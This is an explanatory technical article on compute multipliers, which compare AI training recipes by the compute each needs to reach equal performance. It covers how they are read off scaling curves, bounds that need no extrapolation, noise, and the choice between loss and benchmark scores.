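# Estimating compute multipliers by extrapolating scaling curves, and the error this adds

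## What a compute multiplier is and how it is read off scaling curves

A compute multiplier compares two ways of building an AI model by how much computation each needs to reach the same performance. If an older method needs 10²⁰ arithmetic operations to reach some level of performance and a newer method needs half as many, the newer method has a compute multiplier of 2. AI laboratories use compute multipliers to choose designs for large, expensive models, and forecasters use them to estimate how quickly AI methods improve. The multipliers are calculated from curves that show how performance rises with the amount of training. Often the measurements for one method don't reach the level at which the two are compared, so its curve has to be extended beyond the data. This extrapolation can make the multiplier badly wrong even if every measurement is sound.

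### Training compute, loss and scaling curves

Most work on compute multipliers concerns language models, which learn by predicting text. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model predicts each next token, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, to improve later predictions. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). By a standard approximation, which *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) repeats, training compute is about six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. Training a model with one billion parameters on 20 billion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

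Performance here usually means loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token, so lower is better. The loss is the average, over every token in a test text, of the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. At a loss of 3, the right token typically got a probability of about 5%. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives log-perplexities of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for the company's newest models. Losses of 3 or more are common in academic papers, but they can't be compared directly with OpenAI's figures, because some texts are easier to predict than others and software can split the same text into longer or shorter tokens. Two models' losses are comparable only if both are scored in the same way on the same text.

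A recipe is everything that defines how a model is trained except the amount of compute. It includes the architecture (how the model's layers fit together), the optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts the parameters), the data and the settings. To get a recipe's scaling curve, researchers use it to train models of several sizes, often called a "scaling ladder", and plot each run's loss against its compute. Each point should show the lowest loss the recipe can reach with that much compute, which requires, among other things, a good split of compute between a larger model and more training text. A poor split raises the curve and makes the recipe look less efficient than it is.

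Scaling curves are regular enough that a short formula describes most of them well:

L(C) = E + A × C^(−α)

L is the loss and C is the training compute. E is the loss floor, or irreducible loss, which no amount of compute would remove because even a perfect model could not predict every next word. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) treats E as a property of the text, the same for every model, and uses 1.9 for the web text in its experiments. The reducible loss is L − E. A sets how high the curve lies, and α, the scaling exponent, sets how quickly reducible loss falls as compute grows. Plotted against compute on logarithmic axes, reducible loss is a straight line with slope −α.

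Gundlach and colleagues found a small exponent, 0.093, for a modern Transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models. With that exponent, ten times more compute removes only about a fifth of the reducible loss, and halving that loss takes about 1,700 times more compute.

Notation varies between papers. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, puts the minus sign inside the exponent. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (Chen, Vegesna and colleagues, 2026) divides C by a fixed base amount before raising it to the power, which changes the value of A but not the floor or the exponent.

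### From two curves to one number

The comparison always has two sides. The reference recipe is the one compared against, usually an established design, and the candidate recipe is the one whose efficiency is in question. The compute multiplier is the compute the reference recipe needs for a given loss, divided by the compute the candidate needs for the same loss:

M(L) = C_ref(L) / C_cand(L)

A value above 1 means that the candidate is more efficient. To get C_ref or C_cand from a fitted curve, one solves the scaling law for compute:

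C(L) = (A / (L − E))^(1/α)

*Beam Model Technical Report* calls the ratio "compute efficiency", and its method needs a fitted curve only for the reference recipe. Reflection's researchers train the candidate and record its loss and compute. They then use the reference curve to estimate how much compute the reference recipe would have needed to reach the same loss, and divide that by the candidate's compute.

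If both recipes have runs on either side of a given loss, the compute multiplier at that loss can be found without a formula. The losses in this table are invented and follow the scaling law exactly, with a floor of 1.7 and an exponent of 0.086 for both recipes. The reference needs 1.5 times as much compute as the candidate to reach any given loss.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss, reference recipe | Loss, candidate recipe |
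|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 3.500 | 3.438 |
| 10¹⁹ | 3.176 | 3.125 |
| 10²⁰ | 2.910 | 2.869 |

The candidate's run at 10¹⁹ FLOP reached a loss of 3.125. The reference recipe reached 3.176 at 10¹⁹ FLOP and 2.910 at 10²⁰, so it must pass 3.125 between those two runs. A straight line between them, with both loss and compute on logarithmic axes, crosses 3.125 at about 1.53 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Dividing that by the candidate's 10¹⁹ FLOP gives a compute multiplier of 1.53.

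The multiplier can also be read by starting from the loss of a reference run. The reference run at 10¹⁹ FLOP has a loss of 3.176, which the candidate reaches between its own runs at 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁹ FLOP. The same kind of line between those two runs puts the crossing at about 6.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, for a multiplier of 1.48. The true value is 1.5. Both readings are slightly off because the real curve bends a little between the runs, but the error cannot be large because there is a run on each side. The logarithmic compute axis matters, because a straight line on a linear one would have given 2.7 for the first reading.

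The losses at 10¹⁹ FLOP differ by less than 2%, but one curve needs 50% more compute than the other to reach the same loss. This pattern is usual when scaling exponents are small, and it is a good reason to report the gain in compute, since a 2% lower loss sounds negligible even when it corresponds to cutting the cost of a large training run by a third.

Chen and colleagues used the same method to compare real recipes with a standard Transformer. Their best candidate makes the model deeper partway through training by copying its middle layers and then training the copies separately. Both recipes had runs from about 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOP. For each run of the standard Transformer, they interpolated between the candidate's two nearest runs to find the compute at which the candidate had the same loss. The multiplier was 1.30 at 10¹⁸ FLOP and 1.55 at 10²⁰.

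### One multiplier or a whole function

Those two values come from the same pair of recipes, so the growing model has a separate multiplier for each reference point, meaning the performance and compute at which the recipes are compared. Gundlach and colleagues use different names for the multiplier as a function of compute and for its value at a single point. Their CEG function f (CEG stands for compute-equivalent gain, another name for the compute multiplier) is defined so that the candidate with compute C/f(C) performs as well as the reference with compute C, across a range of C. A CEG multiplier is the value of f at one chosen amount of compute.

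The scaling law shows when the distinction matters. If both recipes have the same loss floor, solving for f gives:

f(C) = (A_ref / A_cand)^(1/α_cand) × C^(1 − α_ref/α_cand)

If the exponents are equal, the power of C on the right is zero and the multiplier is constant, so one measurement at any scale would give its value at every scale. If the candidate has the larger exponent, the multiplier grows with compute. If it has the smaller one, the multiplier shrinks and can fall below 1. Both kinds of improvement are scale-dependent gains. Gundlach and colleagues argue from experiments on small models that such gains account for most past progress in training efficiency. If so, the choice of reference point would matter a great deal.

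People who use the term usually assume that the multiplier is the same at every scale. The blog post *Compute Multipliers* uses the term only for discoveries that improve efficiency at all model sizes, and compares a 20% improvement to owning 20% more GPUs. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Dario Amodei describes a multiplier of 2 as a shift of the whole curve, so that a score on a coding task that used to cost $10 million costs $5 million, and a higher score that used to cost $100 million costs $50 million. This assumes that the curves before and after the improvement have the same exponent, which needs to be checked.

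Averages can hide the same assumption. *Multi-Stream Attention Residuals* (2026) reports that a new way of connecting a model's layers gives a speedup of 1.58 over a standard design at equal loss. This figure is an average over four model sizes, but the fitted curves have separate exponents, so the speedup can vary with model size. To estimate it for a larger model, a reader would need to know whether it rose or fell across the four sizes.

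A multiplier can be stated at the compute of either the reference recipe or the candidate. Gundlach and colleagues use the reference's compute, while *Beam Model Technical Report* uses the candidate's. The choice makes no difference if the multiplier is constant, but it can matter if the multiplier is large and changes with scale. In that case, "30 times at 10²⁰ FLOP" can mean either that the candidate matches a 10²⁰ FLOP reference run using a thirtieth of the compute, or that a 10²⁰ FLOP candidate run matches a reference run that used 30 times the compute.

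### Where the measure came from and who uses it

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) made prominent the idea of holding performance fixed and counting the compute needed to reach it. The target was the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that set off the wave of interest in neural networks. AlexNet scored 79.1% on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, with an answer counted as right if the correct label was among the model's five best guesses. Hernandez and Brown took newer architectures, trained most of them themselves, and counted the operations each needed in training to match AlexNet. By 2019 the best one, EfficientNet-b0, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, because it made 22 times fewer passes over the training images and each pass used half as much compute.

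Hernandez and Brown measured this directly, without extending a curve, because every model in the comparison, including AlexNet, reached the target. The result still depended on the reference point. AlexNet reached 78.8% after 62 of its 90 passes over the data and gained another 0.3 percentage points over the remaining 28. Hernandez and Brown note that the result would have been 30 instead of 44 if AlexNet's training had stopped at 62 passes. The measurement also depended on the schedule for the learning rate, which controls how large each adjustment to the parameters is. A smoother schedule often raised the measured efficiency of the newer models by a factor of 2 to 4.

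Hernandez and Brown also suggested extrapolating scaling laws for language models to estimate how far one would have to scale up an older model to match current ones, since measuring this directly by training the older model at that scale might cost too much.

The name "compute-equivalent gain" comes from *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* by Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023). They wanted a common unit for techniques that improve a model after its main training, such as teaching it to use a web browser, because different papers had tested these techniques on different benchmarks. To calculate the gain, they measure how well a model trained with compute C performs with the technique, estimate the training compute C′ that a model without it would need to do equally well, and report C′/C. They ran no experiments of their own and worked from published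 benchmark scores, so they could often establish only a lower bound on the gain.

Laboratories now use compute multipliers to decide what goes into a model. For Beam, a language model with 23 billion active parameters (those used to process any given token), Reflection tested every proposed change to the recipe, data mixture or numerical format on a series of smaller models, with about 300 million to 6 billion active parameters. It adopted a change if the change reliably raised compute efficiency across the series without harming stability or other test results. It treated differences below 5% as noise and found that models with fewer than half a billion active parameters gave little useful signal. Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote in early 2025 that every leading laboratory regularly finds multipliers, often of about 1.2, sometimes about 2 and occasionally about 10. Academic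 researchers use multipliers to judge individual components. For example, *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that AdamW, the usual optimizer, needs about 1.4 times as much compute as several newer ones.

Forecasters convert multipliers into rates. The 44-fold gain over seven years corresponds to a doubling every 16 months, or about 1.7 times per year. In 2025, Amodei guessed that the rate was about 4 times per year. Hernandez and Brown multiply such gains by the growth in actual compute to get the growth in what they call effective compute. They estimate that the largest training runs used 300,000 times more compute in 2018 than in 2012, and that better algorithms brought the effective increase to 7.5 million times.

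Both groups mostly care about models at the frontier, where they are least likely to have runs of both recipes. A laboratory does not train its largest model again with the old recipe for comparison. Reflection kept the number of training tokens per parameter constant along its ladder, so compute rises with the square of model size, and Beam used about fifteen times as much compute as the largest ladder model. A forecaster who compares today's models with those of 2015 has no runs of the old recipes that come anywhere near today's performance.

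In the last row of the table above, the candidate has a loss of 2.869 at 10²⁰ FLOP, which is lower than any run of the reference recipe reached. Calculating a multiplier there requires extending the reference curve past its measured range, the span of compute over which the recipe was actually trained. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) does this by extending the line through the two nearest runs. In the table, this method gives 1.45 instead of the true 1.5. The error is tolerable because the extension covers less than 0.2 orders of magnitude of compute.

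Published extrapolations can be much longer. On a second dataset, Chen and colleagues estimated their growing model's multiplier at 1.8 for 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP and 2.7 for 10²⁵ FLOP, the budget of a modern large training run. They trained the growing model at the smaller budget, but trained the standard Transformer only up to about 10²⁰ FLOP, so the 2.7 depends on extrapolating the Transformer's curve across five more orders of magnitude.

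## Deciding which curve must be extended, and what can be said without extending it

Whether a multiplier needs extrapolation depends on where the reference point lies relative to each recipe's runs. There are three cases.

| Case | What the runs cover | Curve to extend | Bound on the multiplier without extending it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The reference recipe reached the reference performance, but the candidate never did | The candidate's | Below the reference compute divided by the candidate's largest budget |
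| 2 | A candidate run beat every run of the reference recipe | The reference recipe's | Above the reference recipe's largest budget divided by the candidate's compute |
| 3 | Neither recipe has runs at the compute chosen for the comparison | Both | None |

### Bounds from the runs alone

The bounds need only one assumption, that a recipe's performance improves with compute. Suppose the reference recipe reached the reference performance with compute C_ref, while the candidate was still worse at its largest budget, C_max. The candidate then needs more than C_max to get there, so:

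M < C_ref / C_max

In case 2, a candidate run with compute C_cand beat the reference recipe's largest run, which used R_max. The reference recipe needs more than R_max to match it, so:

M > R_max / C_cand

Each bound limits the multiplier on one side only. In case 1 the true value can be arbitrarily close to zero, and if the candidate's loss floor is above the reference loss, no amount of compute will bring the candidate down to the reference loss. In case 2 the true value has no upper limit.

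How useful a bound is depends on the two runs' compute budgets. If a reference run with 10¹⁸ FLOP beats a candidate run with 10¹⁹, the multiplier is below 0.1, which is enough to reject the candidate at that scale without a curve. If the reference run needed 10²⁰ FLOP to beat the candidate's largest run, at 10¹⁹, the multiplier is only known to be below 10, which rules out very little. With equal budgets the bound is 1, so the runs show which recipe is better but not by how much. Equal budgets are the usual case, because most researchers train all their recipes at the same set of budgets.

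Davidson and colleagues got much stronger bounds from cases where a small model with an enhancement outscored a larger model without it. For example, Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model that can use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, outscored GPT-3 on benchmarks of factual knowledge and mathematics. They estimate that GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP to train and Toolformer about 1.5 × 10²², which puts the multiplier above 20.

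A bound of this kind can't exceed the range of models that someone has trained. On one dataset, every model that could look up related text, down to 172 million parameters, predicted the next word better than every model that couldn't, up to 7.5 billion parameters. All were trained on the same amount of text, so compute was proportional to size, and Davidson and colleagues put the multiplier above 43, the ratio of the largest model's size to the smallest's. A larger model without lookup might have raised the bound.

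The assumption behind the bounds is safe for loss if the recipe is well tuned, since anyone with extra compute could train the smaller model and leave the rest unused. It is less safe for a published model that used its compute badly. In PaLM, a family of Google models, the 62-billion-parameter version with prompts that encouraged step-by-step reasoning outscored the 540-billion-parameter version without them on two sets of mathematics problems. This gives a multiplier of about 9. But all the PaLM models trained on the same 780 billion tokens, so the largest had the least text for its size, and a better-trained model might have reached the same score with much less compute. When Davidson and colleagues repeated the estimate with another family of models, they got values between 1.2 and 2 on seven of eight benchmarks, though most of these were less mathematical, which also lowers the gain.

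The assumption failed on the eighth benchmark. Without step-by-step reasoning, a model with 175 billion parameters scored lower than one with 52 billion. The line through those two scores sloped downward, so the calculation gave an improvement a multiplier of 0.05, which Davidson and colleagues call meaningless. Anyone taking a bound from benchmark scores should first check that the scores rise with compute.

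Even a lower bound of 1 can be useful if the gain is small. Karypis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *LeRoPE*, changed how a Transformer tracks token order, letting it learn 32 numbers that the standard design fixes. They trained both designs at five sizes, up to 2.5 billion parameters. At the largest size, the new design's loss was lower than any standard run's, so they had to extend the standard curve, and got a multiplier of 1.034. They also fitted scaling laws with assumed loss floors from 0.3 to 1.0. These all fitted the standard runs to within 0.006, but gave multipliers from 0.98 to 1.12 at the largest size. The new design had the lower loss at equal compute, so the multiplier there must be above 1, and any fit that gives 0.98 is wrong.

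### A tighter bound for loss curves

A second assumption, that loss curves flatten as compute grows, tightens both bounds. Under this assumption, a straight line through a recipe's last two runs falls faster than the true curve beyond them, so it reaches the target loss too early and understates the compute that the recipe needs. The resulting multiplier is too high in case 1 and too low in case 2, which is why Karypis and colleagues, whose estimate falls under case 2, call theirs conservative. A straight-line extension therefore also gives a bound in each case, and a closer one than the ratio of budgets.

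How close the line's lower bound comes to the true multiplier depends on the axes. For the two invented recipes in the previous section, whose true multiplier is 1.5, the line gave 1.45 with both axes logarithmic, as Qiu and colleagues draw it. With a linear compute axis, which *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* uses, the same losses give only 1.14. Both values are valid lower bounds, but 1.14 would be a poor estimate of the multiplier.

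When two recipes share a ladder, the extension is also short if the multiplier M is close to 1, because the reference recipe needs M times the top budget to match the candidate's largest run. Qiu and colleagues found a multiplier of about 1.4 for newer optimizers, which gives an extrapolation distance of about 0.15 orders of magnitude.

None of this helps in case 3. A candidate may do better than the baseline at every budget tested and still do worse at a larger one, because the curves can cross beyond the data. Gundlach and colleagues compared Transformers with LSTMs, the networks that dominated language modelling before them, using models of at most 29 million parameters. The multiplier was 7.9 at one loss and 29 at a lower one. They then extended both curves to the compute levels of 2017 and got about 77. The trend in the measured values makes a figure above 29 plausible, but no run shows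 how high or low it could be.

### How noise weakens a bound

A bound depends on which of two runs was better, and chance affects this. Two runs of the same recipe end with slightly different losses if they start from different random seeds, which set the model's initial parameters and the order of the data. If the gap in loss between two recipes is no larger than these differences, the runs don't establish which recipe is better.

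Karypis and colleagues checked this by repeating their 217-million-parameter runs with three seeds. The average loss gap between the designs was 0.0066, which was 3 to 7 times the standard deviation between seeds, and the worst run of the new design beat the best standard run by 0.0034. It is therefore fairly certain that the new design is better at that size. At 2.5 billion parameters, they ran each design only once. On their fitted curve, a loss difference of 0.001 at that size corresponds to about 1% of compute, so a multiplier of 1.034 corresponds to a gap of only about 0.003. Seed noise shrank between 217 million and 608 million parameters, so the advantage at 2.5 billion is probably real, but noise could still account for a good part of the 3.4%.

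The remedy is to count a candidate run as better only if its advantage is clearly larger than the noise in the difference. In case 2 this often means using a somewhat larger candidate run, which lowers the bound but makes it more reliable.

Searching through many pairs can instead push the estimate up, because Davidson and colleagues normally keep the highest ratio they find on each benchmark. If the scores are noisy, that ratio is more likely than the others to be inflated by luck, so it may not be a true lower bound.

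### Data and model improvements from 2019 to 2025

In September 2026, Patel and Han published an experiment in which they could measure most of the multipliers directly but had to extrapolate two, both in case 1. They wanted to know how much of the progress in pretraining, the main stage of training on large amounts of text, came from better data and how much from better models.

For each year from 2019 to 2025, Patel and Han chose one published way of building a model and one public collection of text, and they varied the two separately. The models ran from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, with changes to the architecture, optimizer and settings. The text collections ran from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb. OpenWebText has about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. UltraFineWeb is far larger and comes from broad scrapes of the internet, filtered much more carefully.

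They trained models at five compute budgets: 10¹⁷, 3.16 × 10¹⁷, 10¹⁸, 3.16 × 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁹ FLOP. At each budget they tried several model sizes to find the best split between parameters and training tokens. Every run used the same tokenizer, context length and batch size. They tuned the peak learning rate at five combinations of model size and amount of data, then fitted a formula to predict the best value for other combinations. For OLMo-2 they used its developers' published settings for small models. Each point on their scaling curves comes from at least three seeds.

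Because the training texts differed, Patel and Han compared the models by their average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions, instead of by loss. To find how much compute a candidate needed to match the reference's score at a given budget, they looked for the "left-most point" on the candidate's curve that reached that score, meaning the smallest sufficient amount of compute.

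At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the improvement in data from 2019 to 2025 gave a multiplier of 12.0, and the improvement in models gave 3.7. Training on the newest corpus therefore took about 8.3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to match the oldest corpus's score at 10¹⁹, and the newest model design took about 2.7 × 10¹⁸ to match the oldest design's. Patel and Han had trained models at budgets above and below each of these amounts, so neither multiplier required extrapolation.

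The left-most rule favours the candidate slightly if scores are noisy. A lucky result at a small budget can push the curve past the reference score too early, and a later dip doesn't change the estimate. Averaging over seeds reduces this effect but doesn't remove it.

The gains from data and models also looked largely independent. Patel and Han trained every combination of model design and corpus at 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, and found that the sum of a model effect and a data effect explained 88% of the variation in scores. They used one seed for each combination, so some of the remaining 12% is noise.

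The two extrapolated multipliers are for NeoX, a later model design than GPT-2, and the Pile, a later corpus than OpenWebText. Both scored below the 2019 reference at 10¹⁹ FLOP, the largest budget in the experiment, so Patel and Han had to extend both curves to reach the reference score.

All the recipes share one grid of budgets, and the reference point is at the largest budget. A candidate that does better than the reference reaches the reference score within the grid, as long as its multiplier is no more than 100, the ratio of the largest budget to the smallest. A candidate that does worse can reach that score only beyond the grid, so only these candidates need extrapolation. Their measured scores already show that their multipliers are below 1, and extrapolation is used to estimate how far below.

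The size of the multiplier depends heavily on the slope of the candidate's curve. Suppose a candidate scores one point below the reference at the top budget. If its score is rising by four points for every tenfold increase in compute, it needs about 1.8 times the budget to catch up, and the multiplier is 0.56. If its score is rising by two points, it needs about 3.2 times the budget, and the multiplier is 0.32. The runs may not be precise enough to tell these two slopes apart.

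For NeoX even the direction is uncertain, because it scored higher than GPT-2 at all four smaller budgets and lower only at the largest. Patel and Han suggest that benchmark noise may be the reason, and NeoX did have a lower loss than GPT-2 on a separate corpus. They have a more substantial explanation for the Pile, which combines 22 sources, including scientific papers, computer code, legal opinions and patents. Much of that material may do little to help a model answer multiple-choice questions in ordinary English.

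Applying the 12.0 or the 3.7 to a frontier model would be case 3, since none of these recipes has been run anywhere near that scale. Patel and Han expect careful filtering to matter less for large models, which have more capacity to absorb poor text, and they expect some model improvements to matter more.

### Ways to avoid extending a curve

The easiest solution is to lower the reference point until both recipes have runs around it. In case 1, this can mean taking the candidate's best result and finding how much compute the reference recipe needed to match it. *TasteVal* (2026), which tests AI systems as machine-learning researchers, has an example. OpenAI's model o1 had 40 hours on a powerful chip for each task's experiments. Human experts needed an estimated 7% of that compute budget to match its final score, which gives o1 a multiplier of 0.07. The compute here was used for experiments,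 not for training o1, but the calculation is the same.

However, lowering the reference point changes what the multiplier measures and can move it from below 1 to above 1, so the value at one reference point can't replace the value at another. NeoX's multiplier is below 1 at 10¹⁹ FLOP. It is above 1, and needs no extrapolation, if the reference is GPT-2's score at 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, which NeoX beat with the same budget.

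In case 2 the solution is to train the candidate with less compute. In the previous section's invented example, the reference recipe's largest run used 10²⁰ FLOP and reached a loss of 2.910. The candidate beat that loss with the same compute, so the multiplier is above 1. A candidate run with 7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP would reach 2.905, which still beats the reference and raises the lower bound to 1.43. A run with 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP would reach only 2.921, so the multiplier must be below 1.67. These two runs bracket the true value of 1.5 without any formula, and together they use less compute than the 1.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP the reference would need to match the candidate's best loss. The 7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP run beats the reference by only 0.005, so noise would limit how much further the range could be narrowed.

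Researchers can also fix the target before anyone trains a model. *measuring the dark energy of ai progress* describes the NanoGPT speedrun, a competition in which every entry must reach a loss of 3.28 on the same web text as fast as possible on eight identical chips. Every record reaches the target, so comparing records never requires extending a curve. However, a contest at one fixed size and loss can't detect gains that change with scale, and this one measures time instead of arithmetic operations.

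Another option is to compare against a published run of an older model. The largest growing model that Chen and colleagues trained used 1.23 × 10²¹ FLOP and scored 0.387 on a set of benchmarks where GPT-3's 13-billion-parameter version scores an estimated 0.385. That version used 2.31 × 10²² FLOP, about 19 times as much. But the two models were trained on different data, so the ratio includes the effect of every other difference between the recipes as well as that of the growing design. Chen and colleagues treat the comparison as indicative only, and their estimate against a standard Transformer trained on the same data is the much lower 1.8 given earlier.

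If two recipes have no performance level in common, a third can sometimes connect them. An analyst measures the intermediate recipe's compute multiplier over the old recipe at a performance both reached, measures the new recipe's multiplier over the intermediate one at a higher performance, and multiplies the two. The product is the new recipe's multiplier over the old one only if the first multiplier would have been the same at the higher performance. The calculation therefore still assumes something about the old recipe beyond its measured range, even though no curve is explicitly extended.

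The remaining option is to do one more run, which in case 1 has to be a larger run of the candidate. The next budget on Patel and Han's grid would be 3.16 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, about twice the total compute of one run at each of their five budgets. If NeoX reached the reference score at that budget, its multiplier would lie between 0.32 and 1, and interpolation could narrow the range. If it still fell short, the multiplier would be below 0.32.

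In case 2 the extra run has to use the reference recipe, which researchers have the least reason to train again. Chen and colleagues used their large run to train the candidate, which tested the growing model's curve but left the standard Transformer's runs ending at about 10²⁰ FLOP. The runs alone therefore give a bound of only about 0.1. If the estimate of 1.8 is right, a standard Transformer would need about 2.2 × 10²¹ FLOP to match the growing model's loss, so checking the estimate directly would take nearly twice as much compute as the large run.

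## Choosing the performance measure and fitting the curve

If the bounds are too loose and another run costs too much, the remaining option is to extend a scaling curve, which requires choosing a performance measure and then a formula for the curve. Either choice can change the estimated multiplier several-fold, and the data from the runs often isn't enough to determine which choice is right.

### Loss or benchmark scores

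The choice of measure can change both which design looks better and whether estimating the multiplier requires extrapolation. NeoX, the model design that fell behind GPT-2 at 10¹⁹ FLOP in the previous section, had a multiplier below 1 when judged by its average score on those ten benchmarks, a set called OLMES, and estimating it required extending NeoX's curve. But its multiplier is above 1 when judged by loss on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and interpolation would probably be enough to estimate it.

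Loss is a smoother measure than multiple-choice accuracy because every token in the test text affects it, and a slightly better prediction lowers it slightly. A multiple-choice question changes the score only when the model's answer switches between wrong and right. If a model would get half of all possible questions right, its score on a random 1,000 of them has a standard deviation of about 1.6 percentage points. If tenfold more compute adds four points, an error of 1.6 points is equivalent to a factor of 2.5 in compute. Testing both recipes on the same questions removes some of this error.

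Benchmark scores also have a lower and an upper limit. Near either one, a lot of extra compute barely changes the score, so a small error in the score becomes a large error in compute. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (Kotha and Liang, 2026) used loss partly because its 150-million-parameter models did no better than chance on benchmarks. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test where guessing would get 25%, the newsletter Understanding AI gives scores of 32.4% for GPT-2 and 90.2% for GPT-4.1. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't score much above 93% without cheating.

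If both recipes train on the same data, loss is usually the better choice. Earlier work found that models trained on the same text have the same capabilities when they have the same loss, even if they differ in size, architecture or settings. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) checked this for two Transformer designs by plotting accuracy on several easy tasks, such as simple science questions, against loss, and the points for both designs fell on one trend. A recipe that reaches every loss with less compute should therefore also reach every level of capability with less compute.

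This fails when the training data differ, because loss then partly reflects how closely the training text resembles the test text. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) plots scores on HellaSwag, a common-sense test, against loss for models trained on two text collections, C4 and RedPajama. With loss measured on C4, both collections gave the same curve. With loss measured on computer code, the models trained on C4 seemed to score much higher for a given loss. On CoQA, a reading comprehension test, switching from C4 to code reversed which collection looked better. A multiplier based on loss would depend just as much on the choice of test text.

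Loss also doesn't capture improvements made after pretraining. OpenAI notes that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases what a model can do but doesn't lower its perplexity. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool, but notes that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve science problems and write code. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026), gives Kaplan's figures for several OpenAI models. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all had losses between 0.902 and 0.904, but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on an index of general capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, 0.876, but scored 137, below both o1 and o3. A multiplier based on loss would leave out nearly all of the progress from GPT-4o to o3.

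Estimating a multiplier for better data or better post-training therefore requires benchmark scores, even though they are harder to extrapolate.

### Extending a benchmark score

The simplest method assumes that the score rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. Suppose r times more compute raises the reference recipe's score by δ points, and the candidate's advantage at equal compute is Δ points. The multiplier is then:

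M = r^(Δ/δ)

Davidson and colleagues used this method when they had too little data for a better one. In one case, researchers trained a model to pick out correct solutions to mathematics problems. Training it on human checks of every reasoning step, instead of only on whether the final answer was right, added about 8 points. A model with roughly 200 times more pretraining compute scored 20 points higher, so the multiplier was 200^(8/20), or about 8. This estimate required only interpolation, because the 8-point gain was smaller than the larger model's 20-point gain.

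Davidson and colleagues extrapolated much further in their estimate for LATS, an agent that explores many possible actions before settling on one. LATS beat a simpler agent by 39 points on a question-answering test. The only evidence on scaling was a gap of 15 points between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whose training compute differs by an estimated factor of 10. The multiplier is therefore 10^(39/15), or about 400. They call this figure very uncertain because the line is fitted to only two points.

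The method produced its most extreme results for Minerva, a version of PaLM trained further on carefully cleaned scientific and mathematical text. Davidson and colleagues estimated multipliers for this fine-tuning both alone and combined with majority voting, in which the model solves each problem many times and submits its most common answer.

| Benchmark | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning and majority voting |
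|---|---|---|
| MATH | 1,700 | 1,200,000 |
| OCWCourses | 67 | 2,400 |
| GSM8k | 5 | 6 |
| MMLU-STEM | 5 | 12 |

The runs alone support much less for the two hard benchmarks at the top. On both, the smallest Minerva model (8 billion parameters) outscored the largest PaLM model (540 billion), which took about 67 times as much compute. The runs therefore show only that the multiplier for fine-tuning is above 67, and any higher figure comes from extrapolating the line. Davidson and colleagues call some of these estimates "implausibly high" and suspect that a straight line doesn't capture how the scores grow. A likely reason is that scores rise slowly while a test is far too hard for the models and faster later, so a line through the slow part greatly overstates how much compute the reference recipe would need.

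An S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, can follow the slow start and also level off near the top. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, fitted one to the benchmark scores of several thousand models:

q(z) = y₀ + H × σ(a + bz), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

Here z is the base-10 logarithm of pretraining compute, y₀ is the score at the bottom of the curve and y₀ + H is the score at the top. They required b to be at least zero, so that the curve never falls, and kept the top at or below 100%. They fitted the curve to the upper edge of the scores because models with similar compute can score very differently depending on their post-training. About 98% of models should fall below the curve.

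The top of a sigmoid is as hard to estimate as the loss floor if no run comes near it. Suppose ten times the compute raises a recipe's score on a four-choice test from 45% to 65%, and the target is 90%. Three curves that pass exactly through both runs give very different estimates of the compute needed to reach the target. A straight line in log compute gives 18 times the second run's compute. A sigmoid that starts at 25% and levels off at 100% gives 33 times. If errors in the questions lower the top to 93%, as on MMLU, the sigmoid gives about 160 times.

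On models released later, Zhang and colleagues' sigmoid was slightly better calibrated than a more flexible curve. But they tested it only at amounts of compute that both the earlier and the later models covered, specifically to avoid extrapolation, so their results don't establish how well sigmoids extrapolate. The curve for hard mathematics problems also moved over time. They estimate that the best score attainable with a 13-billion-parameter model rose from 3% to 94% between the earliest and the latest models in the data. Because the curve combines models trained with many recipes, a multiplier read from it compares a candidate with the best practice of a period instead of with one reference recipe.

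Some benchmarks have no regular curve to extend. Lourie and colleagues (2025) examined 46 tasks and found that only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably. On the others, scores fell as the models improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, showed no trend, or were too noisy to interpret. They plotted scores against loss instead of compute, so the irregularity came from the tasks, not from larger runs failing to lower the loss.

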